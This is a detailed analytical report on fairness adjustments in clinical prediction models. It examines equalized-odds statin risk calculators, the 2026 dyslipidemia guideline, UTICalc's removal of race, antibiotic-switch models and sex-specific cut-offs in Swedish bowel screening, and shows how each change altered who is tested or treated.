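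The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the metric. AUROC does not change when scores are distorted but patients stay in the same order, as Matos and colleagues note, so it can miss a loss of calibration entirely. F1 and accuracy depend on a threshold and on how common the outcome is, and when most patients have the same outcome, they can stay high for a model that hardly distinguishes between patients. None of these measures weighs the harm of a false alarm against the benefit of a detected case. Of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues found, only one, net benefit within subgroups, was about clinical usefulness.

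Penalties may reduce accuracy more than necessary. Pfohl and colleagues warned that their use of penalties could exaggerate the trade-off, compared with methods that write the fairness criterion as a constraint, and they left open whether constraints would do better. The opioid study gives some reason to think they would, since constrained training closed most of the gap there with no loss of overall accuracy. But it did so for one threshold and mostly with decision trees. Wang and colleagues did not apply the method to their neural network because it needs a model that trains stably on reweighted patients. Pfohl and colleagues used neural networks, so the method may not suit their models.

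## Who would gain or lose statin treatment under the constraint?

It is hard to tell how a loss of accuracy in most medical predictions would affect patients, but American guidelines specify the predicted risk at which a doctor should recommend a statin, so researchers can work out whose recommendation a new risk model would change. Nigam Shah's group at Stanford did this in two 2022 studies that trained models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with an equalized-odds penalty. Both studies were simulations on past records.

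### Where 7.5% and 20% came from

Under the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines of the time, doctors estimated ten-year risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which have separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Doctors were to discuss a moderate- or high-intensity statin with patients whose risk was 7.5% or more, and a high-intensity statin with those at 20% or more. Intensity means how much the drug and dose lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Patients with a risk between 5% and 7.5% could receive a statin in some circumstances.

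The 7.5% threshold dates from 2013. The guideline committee considered 5% and 7.5%, which matched the ten-year event rates in the control groups of the main prevention trials. It then compared how many heart attacks and strokes ten years of statin treatment would prevent with how many extra cases of diabetes it would cause. The committee chose 7.5% because, at that risk, both moderate- and high-intensity statins would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than they would cause cases of diabetes.

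The 7.5% threshold is a cautious expert judgement rather than an exact result of the calculation described earlier, which sets the best threshold from the harm and benefit of treatment. If a case of diabetes were as bad as a heart attack, harm and benefit would balance at a risk of about 2.5% for moderate-intensity statins and about 6% for high-intensity ones. The committee thought a heart attack was worse, which would lower the break-even point, but it never said how much worse. The 2018 guideline added the 20% threshold for a different reason, to steer the patients at highest risk towards the strongest treatment, because trials had shown that larger falls in LDL bring larger falls in events.

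The guidelines also assume that statins cut risk by a similar proportion in all patient groups, which is one condition for using a single threshold.

### A calculator with more equal error rates

Agata Foryciarz and three colleagues rebuilt the calculator to see which fairness adjustment suited the guidelines. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes the work in plain language. The team used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running American cohort studies. None of these people had heart disease or took statins at their first examination. The team sorted them into the same four race and sex groups as the Pooled Cohort Equations and, like doctors using the equations, counted everyone who was not Black in the white groups.

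They compared three models:

- The unconstrained model was a logistic regression on the inputs of the old equations, including race and sex, plus body mass index.
- The group-recalibrated model took those scores and adjusted them separately in each of the four groups to match observed risk.
- The equalized-odds model had a penalty on differences in the smoothed error rates at 7.5% and 20%.

The researchers trained the penalized model with four penalty weights from 0.1 to 1. Only the weight of about 0.46 narrowed the gap in false positive rates while keeping the gap in false negative rates small at both thresholds. The researchers chose this weight after seeing the results for all four, so the model's error rates may look slightly better than they would on new patients.

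This model did well by the measures used in most of the studies in the previous section. Its AUROC on 2,562 test patients was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the unconstrained model, a difference well within the margin of error. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the false positive rate across the four groups fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points.

The team also measured each model's calibration error at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds. They estimated the proportion of people with exactly that score who had an event within ten years, and subtracted it from the score. The equalized-odds model had an error of +0.033 at 7.5% and −0.236 at 20%, so people with a score of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4.2%, and those with a score of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%.

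Deciding whom to treat requires an estimate of how much a statin helps. In the second Stanford study, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that a moderate-intensity statin cuts ten-year risk by 27.5%. They based this on trial evidence that each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL lowers risk by 22%. Moderate-intensity statins lower LDL by about 43%, and the average patient in their data had an LDL of 3.01 mmol/L, so the expected fall is 1.29 mmol/L. This gives a risk reduction of 1 − 0.78^1.29, or 27.5%.

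With that figure, 42 of every 1,000 people at a 4.2% risk would have an event without treatment, and the drug would prevent about 12 of those events. Doctors would have to treat 87 such people for ten years to prevent one event, compared with 48 people at a real risk of 7.5%.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | People treated per event prevented | Real risk at a score of 20% | People treated per event prevented |
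|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.3% | 58 | 19.4% | 19 |
| Group-recalibrated | 7.6% | 48 | 20.0% | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 87 | 43.6% | 8 |

The penalty squeezed the scores towards the middle. If the calibration curve has the logistic shape that the team fitted, the equalized-odds scores match real risk only at around 11%. They are too high for people at lower risk and too low for people at higher risk. Someone with a real risk of 30% would get a score of about 17%.

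People with an actual risk between about 4% and 7.5% would gain a recommendation. They would start a drug that the guidelines did not clearly advise for them, and each would benefit roughly half as much as a patient at the intended threshold. Whether that counts as harm depends on one's view of the 7.5% threshold, because even a 4.2% risk is above the 2.5% at which a moderate-intensity statin prevents as many events as it causes cases of diabetes.

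At the other end, people with a real risk between 20% and about 44% would lose the advice to take a high-intensity statin. They would still qualify for a statin, since their scores would remain above 7.5%. High-intensity treatment aims to lower LDL by at least half, which by the same formula cuts risk by about 31% instead of 27.5%. For 1,000 people with a 30% risk, the difference is about 11 events over ten years.

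Stanford HAI concludes that the equalized-odds calculator would have led to more over- and under-prescribing of statins than the recalibrated one. That fits the numbers if under-prescribing mostly means prescribing too weak a dose. The equalized-odds calculator might prevent more heart attacks and strokes, because far more people have a 5% risk than a 30% risk and it would lead to treatment for more of them. But it would also put more people on a drug with side effects and misinform everyone who reads its risk estimates.

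The penalty mainly worsened everyone's risk scores, and moving treatment from one racial group to another was a small part of its effect. The standard deviation of the calibration error across the four groups rose from 0.4 percentage points to 1.1 at the 7.5% threshold, and from 1.6 to 3.9 at 20%. An earlier published revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations had larger spreads, at 1.8 and 5.3. Since the average error at 7.5% was 3.3 points and the spread between groups was 1.1, the model probably overestimated risk at that threshold in all four groups.

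At the 7.5% threshold, group recalibration reduced the calibration error in every group but widened the spread in false negative rates from 2.0 points to 3.8. At 20%, it made calibration worse for some groups. For Black men, a score of 20% corresponded to a real risk of about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after. The spread in calibration error between groups rose to 3.8 points, almost the same as with the equalized-odds penalty. The team attributed this to the small recalibration set, which had 2,562 people, few of them at high risk.

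The estimates for the equalized-odds model are also considerably uncertain. The 95% interval for actual risk was 2.8% to 5.0% among patients with a score of 7.5%, and 33% to 54% among those with a score of 20%. Neither interval contains the intended threshold, so the model clearly overestimated risk at the lower threshold and underestimated it at the higher one, though the size of these errors is uncertain. The cohorts are also old. The earliest began in 1971, and heart disease and its treatment have changed a great deal since then.

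### The same question in 5.8 million insurance records

The second study is more than 200 times larger. Pfohl and colleagues used claims from American commercial and Medicare Advantage insurance plans. They selected people aged 40 to 75 who had an outpatient visit by the end of 2008, no earlier statin prescription and no history of cardiovascular disease. They followed these patients for up to ten years and tested the models on a quarter of them.

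Their main penalty was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole score distributions. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.056, 0.32, 1.8 and 10, and reported all of them instead of choosing one.

To measure what patients would gain, they adapted net benefit to a drug that lowers risk by a fixed proportion. Their formula simplifies to

net benefit = 0.275 × (share of the group treated) × (average real risk of those treated − threshold)

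If 60% of a group takes the drug and the people taking it have an average risk of 15%, then at a threshold of 7.5% the net benefit is 0.275 × 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.075), or about 0.012. This is equivalent to preventing about 12 events per 1,000 people in the group, after subtracting treatment harms measured on the same scale.

As the theory predicts, the unconstrained model's true and false positive rates followed the groups' event rates, highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients. Increasing the penalty shrank the differences in error rates towards zero, as intended. Each increase in the penalty weight also lowered AUROC in every racial and ethnic group, although the losses stayed modest even at the largest weights.

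Net benefit was more uneven. The two smallest penalty weights changed it little or not at all, and the estimates at the 20% threshold rose slightly. Calibration also improved, because the unconstrained model had overestimated risk in every group and a small penalty happened to correct some of that. Pfohl and colleagues tested whether this explained the gains in net benefit by adjusting each group's threshold for miscalibration and recomputing net benefit. On that measure, no penalty weight beat the unconstrained model for any group. A hospital could get the same improvement by recalibrating the unconstrained model, without lowering AUROC.

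At the largest weights, net benefit fell clearly in every racial and ethnic group at both thresholds, by up to roughly ten events per 1,000 patients. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, and less from the lower AUROC. The scores had bunched around the average event rate of about 11%.

In the extreme case of that bunching, every patient would have a score of 11%. A doctor using the 7.5% threshold would then offer everyone a statin, and one using the 20% threshold would offer it to nobody. Both policies satisfy equalized odds exactly. To show which groups have most at stake, the table applies the formula to the study's event rates and calculates the value of treating everyone.

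| Group | Patients | Ten-year event rate | Net benefit of treating everyone at a 7.5% threshold, events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 88,100 | 7.9% | 1 |
| Asian men | 77,098 | 8.7% | 3 |
| Hispanic women | 235,736 | 10.2% | 7 |
| White women | 2,144,845 | 10.2% | 7 |
| Hispanic men | 197,502 | 10.7% | 9 |
| Women of other race | 522,369 | 10.8% | 9 |
| White men | 1,741,324 | 11.9% | 12 |
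| Men of other race | 357,747 | 12.5% | 14 |
| Black women | 262,559 | 12.8% | 15 |
| Black men | 175,585 | 15.0% | 21 |

At the 7.5% threshold, everyone would get a statin. Asian women would gain almost nothing overall, because so many of them have a true risk below 7.5% that the harm to those patients nearly cancels the benefit to the rest. A model that could identify the higher-risk women would do much better for them. Black men would lose less at this threshold, since more of them should take a statin anyway. At the 20% threshold, nobody would get a statin, and the groups with the most people above 20% would lose the most. A single penalty can therefore lead to overtreatment in one group and undertreatment in another, depending on which threshold a doctor uses.

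Pfohl and colleagues also tested the repair described earlier, which moves each group's threshold to the score at which real risk was 7.5% or 20%. It recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the differences in error rates returned and were at least as large as in the unconstrained model.

The study concludes that assessments based on equalized odds are "likely to be misleading" when event rates differ between groups. This conclusion carries some weight because the same Stanford group had proposed equalized odds for this task four years earlier. However, the two 2022 studies share three authors and much of their method, so they do not independently confirm each other.

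Pfohl and colleagues assume that diagnosis codes in insurance claims record heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, and argue for finding a better measure of the outcome before assessing fairness.

The other assumption is that a statin cuts everyone's risk by 27.5%. By the study's formula, the reduction would be about 19% for a patient with an LDL of 2.0 mmol/L and about 38% for one with an LDL of 4.5. Of two people with the same 7.5% risk, one could therefore benefit twice as much as the other. Pfohl and colleagues used a constant because predicted risk and LDL were almost unrelated among the 32,366 test patients with a usable LDL result. That justifies using the same reduction at every level of risk, but average LDL could still differ between racial groups. If it does, the best risk threshold would also differ between them, even with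 perfectly calibrated scores.

### The 2026 guideline

Both studies tested thresholds that American doctors no longer use. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* retired the 2018 cholesterol guideline and the Pooled Cohort Equations. Doctors now use the PREVENT equations (Predicting Risk of cardiovascular disease EVENTs), which include age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, body mass index, kidney function and current treatment, but not race.

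The thresholds changed as well. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarize the new ones:

| Risk category | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | under 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | A statin is reasonable after discussion |
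| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The exception for younger adults at low risk covers those with an LDL of 160 to 189 mg/dL or a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

Much of the drop in the thresholds compensates for the new calculator, PREVENT. Its estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those of the old equations, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026). The guideline also relies on trial evidence that statins do more good than harm once the ten-year event rate reaches 3%.

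Under the equalized-odds model from Foryciarz's team, patients would have started statins at a real risk of 4.2%. That was overtreatment under the old guideline, but it falls within the new borderline category, where a statin is reasonable. Lower thresholds would not fix the model's miscalibration, however. If its calibration curve keeps the same shape at lower scores, a score of 5% would mean a real risk of only about 1.4%, though this is a rough extrapolation.

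The change is also a practical problem for penalties tied to a threshold. A model trained to equalize error rates at 7.5% and 20% will not necessarily equalize them at 3%, 5% and 10%, so its developers would have to retrain it. The penalty on whole distributions avoids this, but it constrains the scores at every level of risk.

### Who is eligible now, by race and sex

No study has projected statin eligibility under an equalized-odds version of PREVENT. Several have projected large changes in eligibility from the 2026 dyslipidemia guideline itself. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, applied the old and new rules to 24,199 participants in a national health survey, who represent about 180 million Americans aged 30 to 79.

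The firm recommendation now applies at a PREVENT risk of 5% or more, compared with 7.5% or more before. Under that recommendation alone, about 3.0 million fewer adults take a statin or should be offered one. With the weaker recommendations included, which cover people for whom a statin is reasonable, the number instead rises by 20.8 million.

| Group | Taking or firmly recommended a statin, 2018 rules | Same, 2026 rules | Change, percentage points | Change with weaker recommendations included |
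|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.5% | 37.1% | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | 49.9% | 45.8% | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| White | 44.6% | 43.1% | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Black | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| Hispanic | 34.6% | 33.6% | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | 34.9% | 34.0% | −0.9 | +11.0 |

Black adults have the largest net loss of firm recommendations, 0.9 million people, and gain about half as much as the other groups when weaker recommendations are also counted. Diao and colleagues think removing race is the likely cause, since the old equations gave Black adults a higher baseline risk. Men lose firm recommendations and women gain a few, perhaps because the old equations overestimated risk more in men.

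Changing only the calculator and keeping the threshold at 7.5% would have made 10.4 million adults ineligible for statins. Lowering the threshold to 5% would have restored eligibility for 7.4 million of them. Two earlier analyses, including *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues), estimated that changing the calculator alone would exclude 14 to 17 million.

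The estimated fall of 3.0 million may be somewhat too large. Diao and colleagues treat chronic kidney disease and HIV infection as automatic reasons for a statin under both the old and new guidelines, but according to Patient Care (2026), a trade publication, the 2026 guideline added them. If so, the study overcounted the people who qualified under the old guideline, and therefore the number who would lose eligibility under the new one.

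Other estimates also show that more people become eligible when the weaker recommendations are counted. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a study of adults who had no cardiovascular disease and were not already taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Under the new rules, 41% of them are eligible for a statin, compared with 26% before, an increase of nearly 25 million people. Most of the increase comes from the new 30-year rule. About 16 million people aged 30 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10% but a ten-year risk below 3%.

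These projections cannot show whether the new rules are fairer, because the survey has no record of who later had a heart attack or stroke. Without those outcomes, nobody can compute PREVENT's true or false positive rates or check its calibration in each group. If the old equations overestimated risk in Black adults, most of those who lost a recommendation did not need one. If PREVENT underestimates their risk, some will have heart attacks that a statin would have prevented. Diao and colleagues lean towards caution, because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white Americans and are less likely to get a statin when the guidelines recommend one.

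For people near the thresholds, Khan and Eaton advise doctors to use the calculator first, then consider factors the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease, and to use a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries if the choice is still unclear. Diao and colleagues add that health systems have not agreed whether to act on the firm recommendations alone or on the weaker ones too. For Black patients, that choice could matter more than the choice of equation, since the projected change in eligibility is −4.3 points under one policy and +6.2 under the other.

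## Where else has closing an error-rate gap changed who is tested or treated?

The statin studies were simulations on past records, so nobody's prescription changed. Two other efforts to close an error-rate gap did reach patients, through an American calculator for urinary infections in young children and a Swedish bowel cancer screening programme. The calculator's developers replaced one input with two others, and the Swedish organizers set a lower cut-off for women than for men, both without using a fairness penalty.

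### A calculator that stopped using race

About 7% of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have a urinary tract infection (UTI). A missed infection can spread to the blood or scar the kidneys. But children this young can't give a urine sample on request. Getting one quickly means inserting a catheter, a thin tube, into the bladder, which is uncomfortable and can cause an infection. UTICalc, an online calculator from the University of Pittsburgh, estimates a child's risk to help doctors decide who needs a catheter.

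It works in two stages, which Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. First, a logistic regression estimates the risk from what a doctor knows before any test. The original rule recommended a catheter if that risk was 2% or more. A second regression adds the urine results, and the rule recommended antibiotics if the new estimate was 5% or more.

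Version 1, from 2018, used five yes-or-no inputs in the first stage: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, was Black, had a temperature above 39°C, and had no other apparent source of fever. Being Black lowered the estimated risk. *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022) pooled 11 studies and found the same pattern, with the odds of a UTI 2.4 times as high in non-Black children as in Black children. In the studies least prone to bias, they were 4.8 times as high.

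The developers still wanted to know what race was standing in for. Version 2 of UTICalc, from 2020, kept the same model and added an alert for children whose recommendation depended on race. In 2021 the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its own guideline on these infections because the guideline used race as a risk factor. Version 3, from 2022, replaced race with two inputs, a previous UTI and a fever lasting 48 hours or more. In the development data its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 35%, almost the same as version 1's.

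The developers changed the inputs and then trained the model in the usual way. In a separate study, *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model*, Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran (2024) derived three more models to improve racial fairness. They found that no model could improve on every fairness metric at once, and that a fairer model might predict less well overall.

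### Who would get a catheter under version 3

In the 2026 study, Anderson and colleagues ran versions 1 and 3 on the records of 292 children that were not used to train either version. The gap in true positive rates between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points. They then counted the children whose recommendation changed.

| | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
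| Total | 112 | 180 |
| Changed from no catheter to catheter | 27 | 8 |
| Changed from catheter to no catheter | 7 | 35 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 137 |
| Net change in catheters per 100 children | +18 | −15 |

The share of children recommended for a catheter fell only from 59% to 56%, but about a quarter of all the children got a different recommendation. On net, catheter recommendations shifted from other children to Black children. Most of the children newly recommended for a catheter would have no infection, because at a risk near the 2% threshold about 49 children in 50 don't have one.

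The improvement in the true positive rate is much less certain than it looks. Anderson and colleagues estimated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing 100 children at random from the test set, and the standard deviation of the version 1 gap was 34 points. A spread that wide suggests that each draw included only two or three infected Black children, and that the whole test set included between six and ten. The main text doesn't give the number. If this estimate is right, two or three children account for the whole improvement.

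### Pricing the outcomes

Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree to test whether the narrower gap left patients better off. The doctor first chooses whether to use a catheter. If the doctor uses one, the urine test comes back positive or negative, and the doctor chooses whether to start antibiotics. The child then turns out to have an infection or not, and an infection treated with antibiotics has a 10% chance of being resistant to them. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The expected utility of a decision is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the recommended decision is the one with the higher expected utility.

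The utilities come from medical bills. A basic emergency visit costs $900, a visit with a catheter costs $1,300 plus $23.67 for the procedure, and antibiotics cost $4. A child whose infection persists comes back for another $900 visit and more antibiotics. The researchers subtracted a constant, $1,117.50, from each bill, squared the result, and rescaled it so that the best outcome scored 1 and the worst 0. They chose the constant so that the tree would be undecided about a catheter at a risk of 2%, UTICalc's own threshold. Applying their formula to their prices gives these utilities:

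| Outcome | Total bill | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 0.996 |
| No catheter, infection missed | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Catheter, no infection, no antibiotics | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| Catheter, no infection, unnecessary antibiotics | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, infection cured | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, infection missed by the urine test | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Catheter, infection resists the antibiotics | $2,232 | 0.000 |

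Some of these values are hard to defend. A healthy child who had an unnecessary catheter scores slightly higher than a healthy child who went home without one, because $1,324 is nearer to the constant than $900 is. A missed infection scores far worse if the child had a catheter than if they did not, although the child is equally ill. The measure leaves out pain and kidney damage. Unnecessary catheters barely change the score, so the measure can hardly detect the effect of moving them from one group of children to another.

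Average expected utility fell from 0.9504 with version 1 to 0.9499 with version 3. Missing an infection in a child without a catheter lowers utility by about 0.35, so the drop is equivalent to between one and two missed infections per 1,000 children. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, but Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not statistically significant.

Both values of the gap were negative, which by the paper's definition means that Black children had the higher expected utility. This probably has more to do with the method than with the children's health. The tree takes its probabilities from UTICalc, and version 1 gave Black children a lower risk of infection, so their expected outcomes looked better. If version 1 underestimated their risk, the tree did too. The researchers repeated the comparison with recalibrated scores and got nearly the same average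 utility. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were too few infections for recalibration to settle the matter.

They conclude that fairness in predictions and fairness in outcomes can diverge, because fairness in predictions improved significantly (p < 0.0001) and fairness in outcomes did not (p = 0.437). These p-values are hard to reconcile with the margins of error in the same tables. The true positive gap changed by twice the standard deviation of its change, and the utility gap changed by three times the standard deviation of its change, so the utility gap's change should be the more significant. This study is weak evidence for the general point, although the arithmetic of thresholds and net benefit shows that the point is sound.

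### Whether doctors find more infections

*External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race* (Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two versions on real cases, which is a better test than modeling hypothetical ones. It used the records of 185 children with a confirmed UTI and 197 without one, all from a single emergency department. Version 1, which includes race, missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children. Version 3, which does not, missed six, two of them in Black children. Version 3 therefore caught eight more infections in Black children and two fewer in other children, and the two versions had almost the same AUROC (0.734 and 0.738).

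The developers had expected a less favourable result. Clay Smith, who summarized their 2022 review for the website JournalFeed, quotes them as predicting "an 18% increase in testing of Black children" without more infections found. He thought the change reasonable but called for follow-up studies of whether it leads to overtesting. The two results may differ because the samples did. The emergency department study also included only children who had had both a urinalysis and a urine culture, so it can't show how many untested children would be sent for a catheter under version 3.

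Evidence from practice somewhat supports the worry about overtesting. According to *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children*, American children's hospitals tested Black children less often than others, but Black children did not have more missed diagnoses or unscheduled return visits. Among the tested children, 2.4% of Black patients and 3.3% of white patients had a UTI. However, a UTI that a doctor treated as something else, such as an ear infection, would not appear in these records as a missed diagnosis.

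Testing rates were already converging before version 3 appeared. Kyaw, De La Cueva and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments*, used a national survey covering 7,268 visits from 2002 to 2021, all before version 3. Between 2002 and 2012, hospitals tested 26% of white girls but only 13% to 19% of Black and Hispanic girls. By 2017 to 2021 there was no detectable difference, though the estimate for Black girls was compatible with anything from less than half to nearly three times the odds of testing for white girls.

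Since 2023, UTICalc has advised testing above a 5% risk, no testing below 2%, and a decision shared with the parents in between. *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, where doctors made decisions without seeing the study's predictions. The doctors tested 1,157 children and missed two of 111 infections. Testing every child with a predicted risk of at least 2% would have meant 1,719 tests and four missed infections, while a 5% threshold would have meant 731 tests and 20 missed infections.

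Whether doctors follow the calculator at all matters more here than the children's race. The University of Pittsburgh's terms for *UTICalc Version 3.0* allow doctors to use it only as an aid to their own judgement. The Canadian study reports no results by race, and none of these studies measured what happened to Black children after a hospital switched from version 1 to version 3.

### Switching from a drip to tablets

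Patients in intensive care often start antibiotics through a drip and later switch to tablets. Switching earlier spares them infections that drips can cause. In *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024) trained two neural networks to predict, on each day of a stay, whether the patient could switch. They used 8,694 intensive-care stays in Boston and tested the approach on 1,668 stays at other American hospitals. The network with five inputs had an AUROC of 0.78, and the one with 37 inputs had an AUROC of 0.80.

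They counted a group as meeting equalized odds if its true positive rate was no more than 10 percentage points below the average and its false positive rate no more than 10 points above it. This is looser than the formal criterion, and a group with better error rates than average always passes. By this standard, the smaller network failed for patients aged around 90, Native American patients and patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The larger network failed only for patients aged around 30.

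Bolton and colleagues then set separate thresholds for each group, using the same kind of software that Wang and colleagues used for opioid treatment. This brought every group within the tolerance except Native American patients, for whom the smaller network had a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 43%. The test data included an average of only 11 Native American patients, too few to set a reliable threshold or to tell whether it had worked.

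Fixing one group also hurt another. Equalizing true positive rates across ages brought the oldest patients within the tolerance, but the false positive rate for patients aged around 20 rose from 29% to 61%. A false positive here is a day on which the model suggests tablets although the doctors kept the patient on the drip. Of every 100 such days, the adjusted model would wrongly suggest a switch on 61, 32 more than before. (The published table may have the age groups mixed up. The figures in the row for age 90 meet the tolerance but carry a failing mark, and the row for age 70 has the opposite problem.)

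The main text reports these error rates but not how many patients' recommendations changed. The smaller unadjusted network, at the more lenient of its two thresholds, suggested an earlier switch than the doctors made for 70% of patients.

Some of those suggestions might have been right. The records don't show whether a patient could safely have switched, so Bolton and colleagues used what the doctors did as the correct answer. Equal error rates therefore mean that the model's suggestions match past prescribing equally often in each group. If doctors had kept one group on drips longer than necessary, a model could meet equalized odds and still continue the practice. The researchers say the system needs testing on current patients before anyone uses it.

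### A lower cut-off for women in bowel screening

The Swedish case shows how separate thresholds affect patients, though it involves a single laboratory test rather than machine learning. The region of Stockholm and Gotland invites everyone aged 60 to 69 for bowel cancer screening every two years. Participants post a stool sample, and a laboratory measures the blood in it with a faecal immunochemical test (FIT). The programme offers a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to anyone whose result is above a cut-off.

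An older test in the same programme had missed a larger share of cancers in women than in men. When the region adopted the FIT in 2015, it therefore aimed, in effect, for equal opportunity by setting the cut-off at 40 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool for women and 80 for men.

Ribbing Wilén, Saraste and Blom (2022), in *Interval cancers in a population-based screening program for colorectal cancer*, followed the 214,356 people invited in the first two years. They estimated what would have happened to the women if their cut-off had been 80. The table combines the study's two age groups.

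| | Women, cut-off 40 | Women, cut-off 80 (estimate) | Men, cut-off 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 2,212 | 1,230 | 1,845 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,944 | 1,100 | 1,577 |
| Cancers found by screening | 122 | 93 | 135 |
| Cancers diagnosed within two years of a negative test | 41 | 74 | 83 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 56% | 62% |
| Positive tests that led to a cancer diagnosis | 5.5% | 7.6% | 7.3% |

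With a single cut-off of 80, a positive test would have meant almost the same chance of cancer in both sexes, but screening would have missed a larger share of women's cancers. The lower cut-off for women raised their true positive rate well above men's, but a positive test then meant a lower chance of cancer in women than in men. The programme therefore faced the conflict between error rates and predictive value described earlier.

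The lower cut-off led to 844 more colonoscopies and found 29 more cancers, or one for every 29 colonoscopies. Among women with results above 80 and among men, the figure was one in 12, so women had the examination at a lower risk of cancer than men did. The extra colonoscopies were still worthwhile by the figures Rothblum and Yona quote, which justify a colonoscopy at a risk of about 1.1%, because the risk in these women was about 3.4%. By the same reasoning, many men with results between 40 and 80 would probably have benefited too. Ribbing Wilén and colleagues suggest that their findings might be a reason to lower the men's cut-off. The limit is presumably how many colonoscopies a region can afford.

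The estimate for a cut-off of 80 assumes that every cancer found in women with results between 40 and 79 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have taken longer, so the 56% is probably too low. The count of 29 extra cancers doesn't depend on this assumption, since doctors found them.

The women's advantage shrank in *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program* (Ribbing Wilén and Blom, 2023), which added a second round of screening. Over both rounds, the true positive rate was 68% in women and 64% in men, a difference that could easily be chance. With a cut-off of 80 for everyone, the estimated rate would have been significantly lower in women. Part of the explanation is that 43% of women's cancers were in the upper part of the bowel, compared with 29% of men's, and cancers there had much lower FIT results.

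A simulation from Scotland suggests that the same policy would require far more colonoscopies for each cancer found. *Improved use of faecal immunochemical tests for haemoglobin* reports that matching the share of women with a positive test to that of men would require 1,201 more colonoscopies to find 11 more cancers, or 109 per cancer. But Scottish women below the cut-off of 80 had not had a colonoscopy, so the simulation could count only cancers that had since come to light by other means, whereas the Swedish colonoscopies found cancers that had not yet come to light. The Scottish simulation also equalizes the share of positive tests, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity.

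Of the cancers found by screening, 55% were at an early stage, compared with 38% of those diagnosed after a negative test. Earlier diagnosis should save lives, but neither Swedish study measured deaths. As of 2023, Finland and Sweden were the only countries with sex-specific cut-offs.

### Adjusted models that have not reached patients

*Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* describes a model that its developers adjusted for fairness in preparation for clinical use, with separate thresholds for each group. They wanted each patient to get the same result every time, so they replaced the random choice between two thresholds with a weighted average of the two. As a result, the model's error rates may no longer match across groups.

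They also converted each patient's score by dividing it by the threshold for the patient's group to get a ratio x, then reporting x/(x + 1). A patient exactly at the threshold gets 0.5 and a patient at twice the threshold gets 0.67, whatever their actual risk of readmission, so a surgeon who read 0.5 as a 50% risk could be badly wrong.

In maternal health, *Preparing for the bedside* describes a postpartum depression model that a health system was getting ready to use. Its developers compared the model's performance and bias at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Near 0.2, the net benefit was negative in all three of their datasets, so lowering the threshold that far to catch more cases would have done more harm than good.

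The cases differ in how much they show about patient care:

| Case | Method | Evidence on care |
|---|---|---|
| Statins | Training penalty | Simulated on past records |
| Opioid treatment | Reweighting, constrained training or group thresholds | Simulated on past records |
| Antibiotic switching | Group thresholds | Simulated; error rates only |
| UTICalc | Different inputs | Deployed; changes in recommendations simulated |
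| Swedish bowel screening | Sex-specific cut-offs | Deployed; colonoscopies and cancers counted in patients |

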